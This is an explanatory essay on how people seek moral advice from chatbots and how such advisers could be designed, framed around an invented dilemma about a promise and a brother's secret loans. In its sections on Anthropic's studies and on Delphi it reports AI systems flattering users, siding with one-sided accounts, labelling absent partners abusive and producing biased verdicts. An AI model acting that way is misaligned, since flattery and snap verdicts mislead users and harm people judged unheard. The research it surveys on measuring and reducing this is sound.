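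A helper can also make the opposite mistake of treating regret as a sign that the person chose badly. In *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, Scarre defends Williams's idea that the central thought in regret is something like how much better it would have been if things had gone otherwise. People can think this even after choosing the lesser of two evils. Dana can wish her brother had never asked her for the promise and still be glad she told their mother.

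### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equal. Suppose Dana has decided that her mother must know. She could tell her mother herself, or sit beside her brother while he does it. After thinking about both, she can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice, just as one extra coin would settle a choice between two equal piles of money. Now suppose she learns that her brother would be slightly less embarrassed if she did the talking. She may well still be torn. If she is, the options weren't equal to begin with, and Chang would say they are "on a par".

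Some philosophers reply that one option is better and Dana can't tell which. Others say that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that her two options are a borderline case. A chatbot can't settle this ongoing debate for Dana, but the answer affects how long she should keep thinking. If she is only ignorant, another fact or another night's sleep might help. If the options are on a par, more weighing won't produce a winner, and Chang thinks that she can commit herself to one and make it hers. A chatbot that told Dana the first option was 51% right would be claiming a precision that nobody has. It should instead ask what she could still learn that would change her mind and, if she can't think of anything, tell her that either choice is reasonable.

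### Real decisions and invented ones

The most influential invented cases in the psychology of moral reasoning were Lawrence Kohlberg's. In the best known, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg looked at people's reasons, not at whether they would steal, and placed each person at a stage of development, from fear of punishment at the bottom to universal principles of justice at the top.

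Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought this method left out an important part of moral life. *In a Different Voice* (1982) describes an 11-year-old girl, Amy, who wouldn't choose between stealing the drug and letting the wife die. Amy thought Heinz might borrow the money, or should talk it over with the chemist. By Kohlberg's scoring, she seems to have misunderstood the question. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different and perfectly good question, about how to get the chemist to see what the wife needed.

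Gilligan also interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion. In Kohlberg's stories the facts and options are already fixed, but these women had to work out for themselves what the problem was. Many described it in terms of responsibilities to particular people and who would get hurt. Some at first called any attention to their own needs selfish, but later counted themselves among the people they had to care for. So making a real decision includes working out what the decision is about.

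Gilligan is best known for suggesting that women tend to reason about care and men about justice. Her interviews couldn't show this, since she had no men facing the same choice. Walker, de Vries and Trevethan (1987) gave mothers, fathers and children from 80 families some of Kohlberg's stories and also asked each of them about a conflict from their own life. People mostly reasoned at similar stages about both, which counts in Kohlberg's favour, but most of them didn't stick to either care or justice. Jaffee and Hyde later pooled over a hundred studies and found only small differences between the sexes. A chatbot that guessed from Dana's name that she would care more about relationships than fairness would have very little evidence for the guess.

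People's answers to hypothetical moral questions may not predict what they do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told students that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation. The students' answers to trolley-style questions didn't predict who would press. This is only one experiment, and a decision about mice is different from one about a brother, but it's a reason not to rely too heavily on asking Dana what she would do in an imaginary case.

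### Twenty interviews about a kidney

Even invented cases turn out complicated when researchers let people talk about them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. They wanted to know whether the simple models that AI researchers use to predict moral judgments match how people reach them.

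The interviewers asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that chooses who gets a transplant, and to say which facts about a patient should count. They then presented three pairs of patients, describing each patient by years of life expected from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, working hours afterwards, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. In one pair, patient A had one dependent and could expect 10 more years of life, while patient B had no dependents and could expect 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A.

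Many of these models are linear. They multiply each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and add up the results, and the patient with more points gets the kidney. If a model gives two points for each dependent and one for each year of waiting, a second child counts as much as two more years on the list. One participant rejected this approach and considered only whether a patient had any dependents, because they thought losing a parent was an enormous harm whether it happened to one child or two. Half of the participants used a threshold like this or departed from a linear scale in some other way.

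Some participants also weighed a fact differently depending on the other facts. Two thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was. Another gave more weight to waiting time in one comparison than in the previous one, because the patients were more similar in other respects. A linear model can't represent this, since its weight for one fact doesn't depend on the others. If-then rules can represent some of it, but Keswani and colleagues point out that this might take an unmanageable number of rules, and different ones for each person.

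Four of the 20 people also changed their minds as they talked. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but later began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted information that the descriptions didn't contain. A model trained only on the final choices would treat a confident "A" and a reluctant "A" as the same answer.

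One participant who chose A reasoned that ten years is the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult, and added that they "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards. Another wanted a computer to decide so that they wouldn't feel regret or guilt. Williams would probably have found the second remark disturbing. If regret is fitting after such a choice, letting a machine choose doesn't remove the reason for the regret.

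The interview sample is small, and Keswani and colleagues didn't intend the counts as population estimates. The participants were also choosing between strangers, not people they had made promises to or grown up with. And today's chatbots aren't linear models, so they may not share the particular failures of linear models. But the interviews do show that any helper has to deal with stated priorities that may not be settled. If Dana says that her promise matters more than her mother's money, she may be describing a settled view, or one that she will drop when she hears how much money it is.

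Tassella and colleagues suggest scoring each possible action separately on each moral value, instead of adding everything into a single score. Each score is a share of the best score the action could have got on that value. The user sets a minimum for every value, and the system reports a dilemma if no action meets them all. With minimums of 80% and 75%, an action that scores 85% and 80% is acceptable. This design shows which value falls short, so the user can at least see the losing claim. But Dana would have to know her minimums in advance, and several people in the kidney interviews found out what they thought only by trying to decide.

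### What a helper has to find out

The philosophers disagree about much, but nearly all of them would need the same information about Dana. Both Ross and someone who wants to produce the most good have to know what she promised and whom the loans are hurting. Six questions cover most of this information.

1. Who is involved, and what does Dana owe each of them? Her message mentions her brother and her mother. Her brother may have children who eat what the borrowed money buys, and Dana may owe him for something he once did for her. She should also count herself, as some of Gilligan's interviewees learned to do.
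2. What exactly did she promise? A promise to say nothing until Thursday's interview is a smaller thing than a promise to lie for as long as he likes.
3. What would her brother say? The chatbot has only Dana's side. It can ask her to put his case as he would put it himself, but it can't check the result. Often the best advice will be to go and ask him.
4. What can she undo? Dana can tell her mother next week what she keeps quiet today, but she can't untell it. That favours waiting when she is unsure, unless her mother is about to hand over money that she won't get back.
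5. What has she already ruled out, and why? Perhaps Dana doesn't mention talking to her brother because she tried it on Tuesday and he hung up. Perhaps she hasn't dared to. In the first case, telling her to talk to him is useless, and in the second it may be exactly what she needs to hear.
6. What will she owe afterwards, and to whom? Hare's followers would want to know only what good it would do to make amends. Dana should have some answer ready before she acts, because telling her brother first is possible only beforehand.

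A chatbot that asked Dana all six questions at once would be tiresome, and she might give up and do whatever she had already planned. It should start with the question whose answer is most likely to change its advice. For Dana, that is probably the question about her promise, especially whether she made it before or after her brother started borrowing.

Suppose Dana knew when she made the promise that her brother was already borrowing from their mother. Then she agreed to let their mother lend him money without being told why he needed it. The promise plainly covers the present situation, so she needs a serious reason to break it, but she also shares some of the responsibility for the harm the secret has done. A sensible adviser would suggest that she tell her brother today that she won't lie if their mother asks again, and give him until Sunday to tell their mother before she does. If the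 rent money is being spent, she shouldn't wait until Sunday. Either way she will have to explain herself to her mother, and if she breaks the promise she will owe her brother an apology.

Now suppose that he asked for secrecy on the day he lost his job, because he was embarrassed, and started borrowing a month later. Dana promised to keep quiet only about the job, and her brother has been stretching that promise to cover the loans. She can tell him so. She can also tell her mother, without mentioning the job, not to lend him any more until the two of them have talked about money. Her mother may guess the rest, and her brother may be furious, but Dana will owe him an explanation and not much of an apology.

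## How do people already use AI for moral guidance?

Many people take family quarrels to a chatbot. Pollsters have asked how many do, and researchers have used software to analyze what people type in millions of conversations. Most of this research is about personal advice, a much wider category than moral questions. Hardly any of it looks at moral questions specifically, so it takes some effort to separate them out.

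### Who asks

The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults in October 2026. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% of them used AI chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z. Of the about 420 people who used chatbots this way, 54% found AI more helpful than their friends and family, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. This group probably leaves out people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped using it.

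Other British polls give different totals. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* puts the share at 18%. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 837 of 2,000 adults, or 42%, had turned to AI for advice. The polling firm Opinium ran both the Uswitch survey and the Social Market Foundation's, with samples of the same size, so the gap between Uswitch's 42% and the Foundation's 21% probably comes from how the questions defined advice.

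The polls agree more on who asks chatbots for advice. Young people do so more than older people in both Britain and the United States. News Anyway's *AI Chatbot Relationship Advice Is Reshaping Intimacy, Experts Warn* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which one in five Americans under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with roughly one in ten aged 30 to 49. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Large Language Models in the UK*, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, found that 31% of regular users went to chatbots for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. Women did so more than men.

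None of these pollsters asked about right and wrong. Someone who wants help with a dating profile counts the same as Dana.

### What people ask Claude

Researchers at an AI company can see what people actually typed. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. An automatic classifier found that in about 38,000 of these, or 6%, someone asked what they specifically should do in their own life.

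The researchers sorted the conversations into nine domains. Health and wellness made up 27%, career 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The nine domains covered 98% of the conversations, which leaves about 22% for the other five: personal development, law, parenting, spirituality and ethics. Even if all of that 22% were about ethics, it would be only about 1.3% of all conversations with Claude.

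Moral questions are more common than this suggests, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Dana's would go under relationships, or perhaps personal finance. A nurse asking whether to report a colleague for drinking would go under career, and a father asking whether he may read his daughter's messages would go under parenting. Yudkin and colleagues found that obligations to particular people are among people's most common worries, and nearly all of those would go under topics other than ethics. The ethics category presumably contains only conversations where the person mentions morality herself.

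Counting every relationship conversation as moral would be just as wrong, since some people only want to know how to talk to someone they are attracted to. The classifier also left out requests for opinions in general terms, so it wouldn't count "Is it ever right to break a promise?" even if the person asking was about to break one.

### Agreement under pressure

The sycophancy rates that Willison quoted (9% overall, 25% for relationships) come from this study, which also found a rate of 38% in conversations about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, so with a 25% rate they account for about a third of the sycophancy found.

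Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people find romantic intentions in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. If Dana wrote that her brother was manipulating her, the worry would be that Claude would agree without hearing his side.

Anthropic found that people argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% across subjects, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people argued, against 9% where they didn't. Together, these findings explain very little of the 25% sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. Six more arguments per hundred conversations, each adding nine percentage points to the risk, would raise the rate by about half a point, but the gap between 9% and 25% is 16 points. Unless arguing has a much stronger effect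 in conversations about relationships than elsewhere, most of the gap has another cause. The most likely cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side of the story.

To train newer models, the researchers collected the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They created fictional relationship conversations that used these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution.

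Anthropic tested its new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones where earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In one case, a person asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the person objected. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

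The halved rate for Opus 4.7 comes from this test, for which the researchers picked conversations where earlier models had failed. We therefore can't conclude that the 25% has fallen to 12.5%. The test may also slightly overstate the newer model's improvement, because a different model would probably fail on somewhat different conversations.

Using Claude at every stage is also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the conversations, and another copy of Claude graded the training replies. If Claude tends to mistake a certain soothing tone for kindness, a grader built on Claude may well do the same. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of labels by hand, using conversations that people had given permission to read. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the main sample, but it means outsiders can't repeat the check and have to rely on the company. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's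 users aren't representative of the population and that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also published the unflattering 38% figure, which suggests it wasn't only trying to look good.

### Asking for a ruling

Dana could ask for the same help in different ways. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by whether the person hands over the judgment or keeps it. An oracle request asks the chatbot to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording. The paper distinguishes four tasks, each with an oracle and a non-oracle version. The examples here are Dana's.

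| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Is my brother using me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain why he wants this kept quiet?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to tell Mum?" | Deliberator: "What would people on each side say about telling her?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I tell her tonight?" | Strategist: "What are my options before the weekend?" |
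| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write Mum a text about it." | Editor: "Here's my text. Can you make it kinder?" |

The ladder of help in the first section ranks what a chatbot does, while these categories describe what a person asks for. The two don't have to match, since Dana may ask for a ruling and get a question back.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label about 68,000 messages from two public collections. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, contains conversations between 1,058 people and various models. Two human experts labelled a sample of 219 messages and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other. In both collections, more than 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging right and wrong were oracle requests.

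The 90% figure may partly reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions. People ask a friend "Was I wrong?" when they want to talk something over, and they rarely ask what factors might shape the answer. The figure also doesn't cover Dana's original message, which asked what she should do. For requests like hers, about choosing, the oracle share was only 44% in one collection and 45% in the other.

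An experiment in the same paper helps show whether people ask AI for rulings out of habit or because of how they see AI. The researchers asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI model, while others believed they were talking to another participant but were really talking to one of the same models playing a person. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. People therefore also ask for rulings when they think they are talking to a person, but they ask AI nearly twice as often. The models wrote differently when they played a person, which may explain part of the gap.

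How a chatbot behaves also affects what people ask of it. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 95,405 messages from a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, contradicting or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests were slightly more common with the flattering and contradicting chatbots, at 5.4% and 5.5% of messages, than with the balanced one, at 4.4%. People asked the contradicting chatbot for judgments of right and wrong increasingly often as the weeks passed. The researchers had designed it to be judgmental, which seems to have encouraged these requests. When developers say that users demand verdicts, the design of their chatbots may be part of the reason.

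### Fifty-two people look at their own messages

Public collections miss much private use, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate their chat histories. Fifty-two Americans donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The researchers received only the labels, not the conversations.

The share of oracle requests rose fairly steadily over those years, with a correlation with time of 0.80 (1 would be a perfectly straight rise). The clearest increases were in requests for decisions and for interpretations of people. The researchers don't report a significant rise in requests for moral judgment among these donors. In WildChat, requests for moral judgment rose as a share of personal questions, but not significantly as a share of all messages. There is therefore better evidence that people increasingly ask AI to decide things for them than that they increasingly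 ask it what is right. The models also changed a great deal over the same period, so some of the rise may reflect better answers rather than people becoming less willing to decide for themselves.

Before seeing their results, the donors guessed which kinds of request they made most often. Only 12 of the 52 got the top one right. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, though it was first, and asking for considerations on both sides of a moral question second, though it was second to last. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!", and another felt "a little gross".

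Afterwards, 24 participants said they would like an AI system to answer subjective personal questions with an equal balance between telling them what to do and helping them reach their own conclusion. Another 22 leaned towards reaching their own conclusion, and six towards being told what to do. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for rulings, while seven wanted to use AI more.

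These answers deserve some caution. Although the researchers took some care not to push people, for instance by never mentioning possible harms beforehand, the charts contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few adults will happily describe themselves the first way. In a separate test with 200 people, most preferred the more directive replies when asked simply which they liked better. About half the donors (25) also thought they were using AI about the right amount. The donors were also unusual, since each had held more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and used it regularly for personal matters. The safest conclusion is that many heavy users don't know how often they ask AI what to think or do, and that some dislike it when they find out.

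### The chatbot as moral arbiter

A request for a ruling matters less if the chatbot doesn't give one. In their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, mentioned earlier, Sharma and colleagues looked at both what users said and how Claude replied. One risk they measured is that a person lets the AI make her moral judgments, so that its values could replace hers. They call this "value judgment distortion potential" and rate it on four levels.

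At the lowest level, labeled "none", Claude helps a person clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At the "mild" level, she occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but makes the final decision herself. At the "moderate" level, she regularly asks Claude to judge, and Claude becomes an arbiter of right and wrong. The researchers' example is "tell me if I'm a good person". At the "severe" level, she systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

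According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe, which together make up about 2% of conversations. This is probably the closest thing available to an estimate of how often people ask Claude a question about right and wrong and get its opinion, though it includes opinions on politicians as well as relatives. It is also higher than the ethics domain's share in the guidance study, which was at most 1.3%. The two studies used different samples and classifiers, but the comparison fits the suspicion that many moral questions were classified under other headings.

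Software grouped and summarized the 7,883 moderate and severe conversations so that nobody had to read them. In one group, people asked about their partners over 15 to more than 200 exchanges. They asked "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation", and Claude called the partners abusive or narcissistic and told people to leave or block them. In another group, which covered workplace conflicts, legal disputes and public figures, Claude sometimes divided up the blame in percentages. The judgments were most often about people in the user's life, and next most often about the user's own conduct.

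In nearly all of these conversations, people had asked for the verdict, and they rarely disputed it. They kept coming back for more rulings on the same situation, but most of these conversations didn't escalate, unlike those in which Claude confirmed false beliefs. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude obliging, and concludes that reducing sycophancy won't be enough. Dana might get a frank verdict that her brother is in the wrong without having judged the situation herself.

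One of the measure's two weaknesses is the accuracy of its classifier, Claude Opus 4.5. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is easy on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The other weakness is the scale's philosophical assumption, held by Sharma and colleagues, that each person must discover her values for herself. A chatbot that laid out perspectives would score best, and one that plainly told a man it was wrong to read his wife's letters could score worse, even if he needed to hear it and then agreed. People who think good advisers sometimes say "don't do that" will consider some of the 2% harmless or even good. Few would say that about the severe cases, or about a chatbot that calls someone's boyfriend a narcissist without ever hearing from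 him.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend covers distorted beliefs and actions as well as moral judgments, and the researchers can't tell whether people changed, the models changed, or different people started giving ratings.

### After the conversation ends

Suppose Claude tells Dana to give her brother until Sunday, and she types "ok thanks" and never returns to the conversation. Researchers who read the transcript can't tell whether she followed the advice, ignored it or told her mother that same night.

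Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people had adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, and found none in their main sample. But they could detect this only when someone returned to the same conversation and expressed regret, so they could have missed people who had come to think of a chatbot's judgment as their own. Anthropic did find such signs in some of the conversations that users rated. Users liked these conversations less than average, but liked conversations with only the potential for this more than average. A thumbs-up given before anyone has acted on the advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice was good.

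In a Uswitch survey, 23% of the 837 people who said they had turned to AI for advice also said a chatbot's advice had been wrong and had caused a real problem. About a fifth of that group, roughly 40 people, reported a damaged relationship. The survey covered all kinds of advice, not just moral advice, and respondents judged for themselves what had caused the damage. Experiments, covered in a later section, are a better way to find out how advice affects people.

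Transcripts also seldom show whom people would have asked otherwise. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had also looked for support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The remaining 78% may have asked nobody else, or may not have mentioned it. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. News Anyway cites a YouGov survey in which 13% of American adults, and 23% of those under 30, had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human.

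Dana has a reason to be one of them. Her promise rules out most of the people who know her brother well enough to advise her, and typing the story into a chatbot may not feel like telling anyone. Even a mediocre conversation might help her think if she would otherwise have kept the story to herself. But if she would have called a sensible friend who has never met her family, the chatbot has replaced someone who could have asked her a week later how it went.

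Anthropic proposes to interview people after they have received guidance from Claude. The interviews should help establish what people did, but they may be less reliable about whom people would have asked instead of Claude. That question requires people to describe their own habits of seeking advice, and 40 of the 52 donors couldn't name the kind of request they made most.

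## What forms could the help take?

Philosophers and AI researchers were designing machines to give moral advice years before ChatGPT existed. They disagree mainly about whether the machine should give a verdict, and whose values a verdict should rest on. To compare the designs, suppose Dana sends her story to each machine and asks what she should do. Dana and the replies she gets are invented.

### An adviser that uses Dana's own values

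People often fall short of their own moral standards, and *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software to help them meet those standards. The paper's simplest example is someone who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away. She doesn't know what the cup is made of or whether the contents of the nearest bin get recycled, and she doesn't have time to find out, so she guesses wrong even though her values are fine.

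Giubilini and Savulescu take the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" as their model. In Firth's theory, calling an act wrong means roughly that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no personal stake, feels no distorting emotion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. No human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think the right software could help a person come closer to it.

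The user first gives the software her principles. She can state them directly, or answer questions about cases so that the software can infer rules from her answers and store them. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one that a Catholic moral expert helped to program. The software then gathers the facts that matter to those principles, works out how well each option satisfies them, and recommends the best one. It can also rank the other options.

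Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, the artificial moral advisor can give two people different advice about the same case, because its "you ought to do this" means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu call this "quasi-relativistic". It is only partly relativistic because a panel of moral experts would set "moral filters" that exclude some principles and, for example, stop the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that killing or stealing is occasionally right and that the advisor would be unreliable in such cases, but they expect these to be rare.

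Filters like these would miss many ordinary bad principles. A man who believes that his wife owes him obedience may have no wish to kill or steal, and the advisor could help him apply his belief more consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will make people reconsider their principles. The advisor might tell someone who enters a strict utilitarian principle to give away half her income, and she might then soften the principle and give a third. But this works only if the user dislikes the advice, and the husband may like his. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the advisor could propose other values, or even try to persuade the user. They reject relativism and see the user's values as a practical place to start. An advisor that argued the husband out of his belief would help him and his wife, but it would no longer be working only from his values.

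The design suits the decision about the cup better than it suits Dana's. Only her brother knows most of the facts she lacks, and the software would ask her to enter how much her promise matters, which she is unsure about. It also treats everyone equally unless told otherwise, so she would have to specify how much more she owes her mother than a stranger. Giubilini later raised a similar objection with Porsdam Mann and other colleagues in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), which points out that people's values often change and that people often can't state them.

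If Dana had told the advisor that she valued protecting people from harm most and keeping promises second, it might reply, "By your own values, the best option is to tell your mother today. The second best is to give your brother until Sunday to tell her. Saying nothing is the worst."

Giubilini and Savulescu would also like to connect the advisor to sensors on the body. A study they cite linked low blood sugar to more aggression between spouses, so the advisor could suggest postponing a difficult conversation when a user's blood sugar is low. It might advise Dana to eat something before she rings her brother.

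### Delphi's short verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Users typed a few words describing an action and got a verdict such as "It's rude". Delphi's answers came from other people's judgments, so users didn't have to enter any principles.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a language model that judges everyday situations, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with a model they had already trained on common-sense questions, since judging an act often requires knowing its effects. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans whom they paid to label examples online. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that someone could show many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. Delphi's design assumes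 that a machine can learn these patterns from examples without anybody writing down the rules.

Delphi was good at adjusting its answers when a few extra words changed a case. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples it hadn't seen in training, it matched the paid workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But these examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures how well Delphi predicted one group's answers to one kind of question, not whether those answers were right.

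People began mocking Delphi within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Users also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. Nautilus reports that Delphi called it acceptable to tell a Christian that God doesn't exist but wrong to tell a Muslim. The website soon carried a disclaimer, and then three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. The researchers wrote that neither the model nor the demonstration was meant to give people moral advice.

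Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that a system that makes moral judgments, such as Delphi, can't avoid giving advice, because calling an act wrong tells people they shouldn't do it, whatever the system's builders intended. They also objected that averaging people's current opinions can't replace the arguments through which people change their minds. And they noted that some of the judgments weren't moral. For example, Delphi called it bad for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is true as a matter of health, not morality.

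Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a tool for predicting people's judgments and don't claim that it gives moral truth. They have used it to help detect hate speech and to help another model write kinder stories. Predicting what people would call rude is a reasonable purpose, and harmless enough when nobody takes the prediction as guidance. But Talat and colleagues are right that when a public website answers moral questions, its answers will look like guidance to many visitors.

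The 2025 paper also reports Delphi's failings. The researchers tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor, homeless or lower-class. With the wording changed to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%, so some of Delphi's errors may have come from confusing how the world is with how it ought to be.

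Rawls later decided that people's judgments and general principles should correct each other. Delphi's builders didn't think crowd judgments were enough either, and they tried this approach in one version of the system. It splits a description into parts, gets a verdict on each, and checks the verdicts against ten moral rules, such as the rule against killing. It then looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. This version was meant to handle cases like "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where a person would see at once that the jobs don't matter.

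Dana would have to reduce her story to a phrase. "Breaking a promise to my brother" and "warning my mother about a bad loan" can describe the same act, but Delphi might well label the first wrong and the second acceptable. If she typed "telling my mother my brother's secret" and got "It's wrong", she would learn roughly how some Americans would judge a phrase that leaves out the loans.

### An assistant that only asks questions

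Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020 to help people get better at moral reasoning. The user tells the assistant what she thinks and why, and it questions her until she has a view she can defend. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* explains that the assistant would have no built-in ethical perspective and wouldn't simply tell the user which act is ethical.

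Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, list five ways this assistant would help. It would check the facts behind an opinion, ask what the user means by her moral terms, point out contradictions, look for bias, and suggest how to carry out her decision. It might ask Dana how she knows that her mother can spare the money, or whether she counts silence as lying. If she said that promises are sacred but that she would break this one over the rent, it would ask how both can be true. It might ask whether she would be as patient with a cousin as she is with her brother. Once she had decided, it could tell her how other people have broken similar news.

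In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara develops this idea into a chatbot called SocrAI. It would question people so that they learn to test their own moral beliefs, even if they never agree on a definition of a concept, usually a virtue, as Socrates wanted the people he questioned to do.

The assistant still relies on a view of what good moral thinking is. It assumes that a belief is better if it is clear, consistent and supported by evidence. That is hard to dispute, but an egoist who thinks clearly and has the facts right could meet all three standards. Lara and Deckers therefore want the assistant to check the user's judgment for "ethical plausibility" as well. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) observe in *AI Moral Enhancement* that this moves towards moral content, even though the assistant is supposed to present it neutrally. Somebody has to decide which judgments count as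 implausible, and telling a user that hers is one of them comes close to telling her it is wrong.

The assistant might reply to Dana, "You say that a promise is a promise. Did you know about the loans when you made it? If you didn't, what exactly did you promise?" These are good questions, but she has to answer them herself, and the assistant will then ask more.

### Provoking Dana into thinking

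Landes and colleagues support the Socratic assistant, but they argue that the user's attitude to a reply matters as much as its wording. If Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself. Landes and colleagues call an advisor that tells people what is right an "authority machine", and one that helps them see it for themselves an "inspiration machine". They prefer inspiration machines because they think people who merely follow advice don't become better at acting morally. This argument also bears on whether people should take moral advice from machines at all, which is discussed later.

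An inspiration machine can respond to a user's choice or opinion with a question, a bit of moral theory or a debatable claim, and leave her to do the rest of the thinking. The claim that steak is the right choice because it gives the most pleasure, for example, might lead a thoughtful diner to work out why she disagrees. A question can be more directive than that, since "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can amount to telling her not to.

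This design can still help when the machine makes some mistakes. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper. He doesn't know of any mistake, but the joke makes her realize that she has made one. A chatbot's false or unfair remark could help Dana in the same way if it made her check something and she didn't simply believe it.

The designers admit that this kind of thinking is tiring and sometimes infuriating, and that people must think the machine is worth listening to. Sonja might laugh off a joking question from Rahij, but she would check her work if a colleague trained in statistics asked the same thing. Making the machine credible may be the hardest part of the design to get right, because many people will obey a machine that seems competent enough to argue with, especially at the end of a long day.

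The AI might provoke Dana by replying, "Your brother has you vouching for a borrower with no income. Would you do that for a friend?" She may answer that this is unfair because he has an interview on Thursday, and then realize that she could ask him to tell their mother by Friday. Or she may believe the reply, stop thinking, and call her brother in a rage.

### Setting out the conflict

Tassella and colleagues also describe a "Moral Observer" that warns people about conflicts they haven't noticed. Someone about to start a washing machine may not know that the grid is strained and that a coal plant will have to supply the extra power. The observer tells her, so she can weigh convenience against the environment. Dana already knows about her conflict, but her brother may not have noticed his. If he asked a chatbot to help him word a request to their mother for another loan, it could point out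 that she would be lending without knowing he is out of work.

A "Moral Organizer" would then lay the conflict out. It would gather what the user has in mind, what she knows but isn't thinking about, and what she doesn't know, and show her the options with their likely consequences. The 2023 paper also describes three ways of helping her to settle it:

- She chooses from a list of options each time. This is the easiest to build, but it leaves her with most of the work.
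- She states her priorities once, and the system applies them. This saves effort later, though her priorities may depend on the situation.
- The system infers her priorities from questionnaires or from watching her everyday life. This asks the least of her, but it is intrusive and may not be possible yet.

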